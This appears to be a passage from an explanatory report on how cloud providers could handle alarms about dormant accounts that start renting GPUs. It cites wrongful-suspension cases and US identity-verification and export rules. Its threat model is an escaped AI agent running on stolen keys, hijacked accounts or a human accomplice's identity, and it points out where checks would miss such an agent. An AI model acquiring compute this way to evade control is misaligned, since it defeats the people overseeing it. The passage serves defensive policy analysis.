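Having staff review an alarm before acting doesn't always prevent a mistake. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial technology company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic told Belo that its automated systems had detected many signs of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them, but it did not specify a violation. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that employees lost their conversation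 histories and the connections between Claude and their other tools until Anthropic restored access, more than 15 hours after Belo's chief technology officer complained publicly. Anthropic apologised, and the officer said the suspension was apparently a false positive.

A provider may suspend a customer again after clearing it once. SSLMate, which manages website security certificates, writes in *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again* that, after a suspension in 2024, Google suspended its cloud access on two successive Fridays without notifying it.

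Google describes wrongful suspensions as rare, but the published cases can't confirm or refute that because they mostly involve customers who could attract attention. The number of unreported cases is unknown.

### Responses short of suspension

A provider that expects most of its alerts to be wrong can choose a response that does little harm to an innocent customer. The table lists four responses, from least to most harmful to that customer.

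| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Effect on a returning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A few minutes of somebody's time | None, unless the real owner reads it and acts |
| Identity check before new work can start | Minutes if the owner is available, days if the owner has left | Stops an agent that has only a stolen key; a human accomplice could pass it |
| Hold on GPU quota | A delayed launch or failed recovery test, while existing services keep running | Prevents new GPU servers, but leaves GPUs already running and calls to hosted models |
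| Suspension | Loss of everything in the account, with a slow recovery | Stops whatever the agent runs in that account |

A provider could easily send a notice to all 612 flagged customers, or even to all 20,000. But like Google's dormant-account alert, the notice may reach only a former employee or the agent itself.

Holding the GPU quota suits a dormant account fairly well, since the account presumably wasn't using GPUs the day before. It would also give the provider time to ask questions before any model started on a new server. Holding the quota is riskier when the customer is already busy. According to The Stack, Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, blames a 2023 incident on Google automatically lowering Railway's quota and then refusing to raise it.

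The Railway outage shows why suspension should usually be the last step, unless the account is already doing harm, such as scanning other companies' networks. Google reversed its decision within minutes, but that did not undo the damage. If the provider in the example suspended all 612 flagged accounts and each was down for eight hours, innocent customers would lose about 4,900 hours of service a month to stop one agent. Most of those hours would do less harm than Railway's did, because the accounts had been idle for six months. The important exception is standby systems that a company has just started because its main ones have failed.

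Providers can also block only the service being misused. Google says it normally warns people who break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only that product. For a returning account, this would mean blocking AI services and new GPU servers while leaving storage and email alone. In practice, a block may still affect other services. Sharma describes another developer who said that a freeze on his Google payments account also stopped his advertising income and then removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays its creators.

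### The US proposal to verify foreign customers

At many providers, the identity check could be only as reliable as the provider's record of who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed on 29 January, would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) compares this with the identification programmes that banks have had to run since 2003. The proposal would also let the department restrict business with particular people or countries, and require providers to report foreign customers' training of certain large AI models.

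The rule has apparently been pending for almost three years. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA tracker of AI legislation, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Brief searches found neither a final version nor a withdrawal. The national emergency that the rule addresses, over malicious foreign activity online, remains in force. The president continued it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

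A different US rule on cloud customers took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). It is meant to stop companies based in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the threshold for a licence at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16 bits has about 990 × 16 = 15,840 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, but an agent on one or two GPUs would be far below that threshold.

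The 2024 proposal has no such minimum for identity checks, so it could cover an agent's single rented server. It applies to services where customers can run software they choose. That includes GPU servers and the cheap CPU server an agent might use to call a model hosted elsewhere, but apparently not the hosted model itself. The reporting duty covers only training, so an agent's inference wouldn't trigger it.

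Checking identity when an account opens would make it harder for an agent to rent machines in its own name, since it would need forged documents or a human willing to lend an identity. If the agent came back later, investigators would at least have a name to start from. Resellers are a weak point because, according to Mondaq, foreign resellers of cloud services generally don't track who their customers are, although the proposal would make American providers responsible for their resellers' compliance. The check wouldn't cover American customers at all, and it would miss an agent in a hijacked account because the real owner had already passed it, perhaps years earlier.

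To catch a hijacked account, the provider would have to check the customer again when the account became active. The executive order behind the proposal could allow this, because it covers foreign persons who "sign up for or maintain" accounts, not only new customers, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). A US banking proposal from November 2026 offers a model for the timing. Banks would re-verify the owners of a corporate customer when new facts cast doubt on earlier information or when that information had become stale, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). Six months of inactivity followed by a request for GPUs could reasonably meet either condition.

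A provider could apply such a check to every dormant account that returns, without waiting for a GPU alarm. At five minutes each, 20,000 checks a month would take about 1,700 hours of customers' time, roughly a third of the hours of service lost in the example with 612 suspensions. The provider wouldn't be accusing anyone, and the check would stop an agent that had a key but couldn't answer as the owner. It would mainly disrupt scheduled jobs. A yearly program that starts at three in the morning under a service account can't reply to a text message, so it would have to wait until the provider found a person who could vouch for it.
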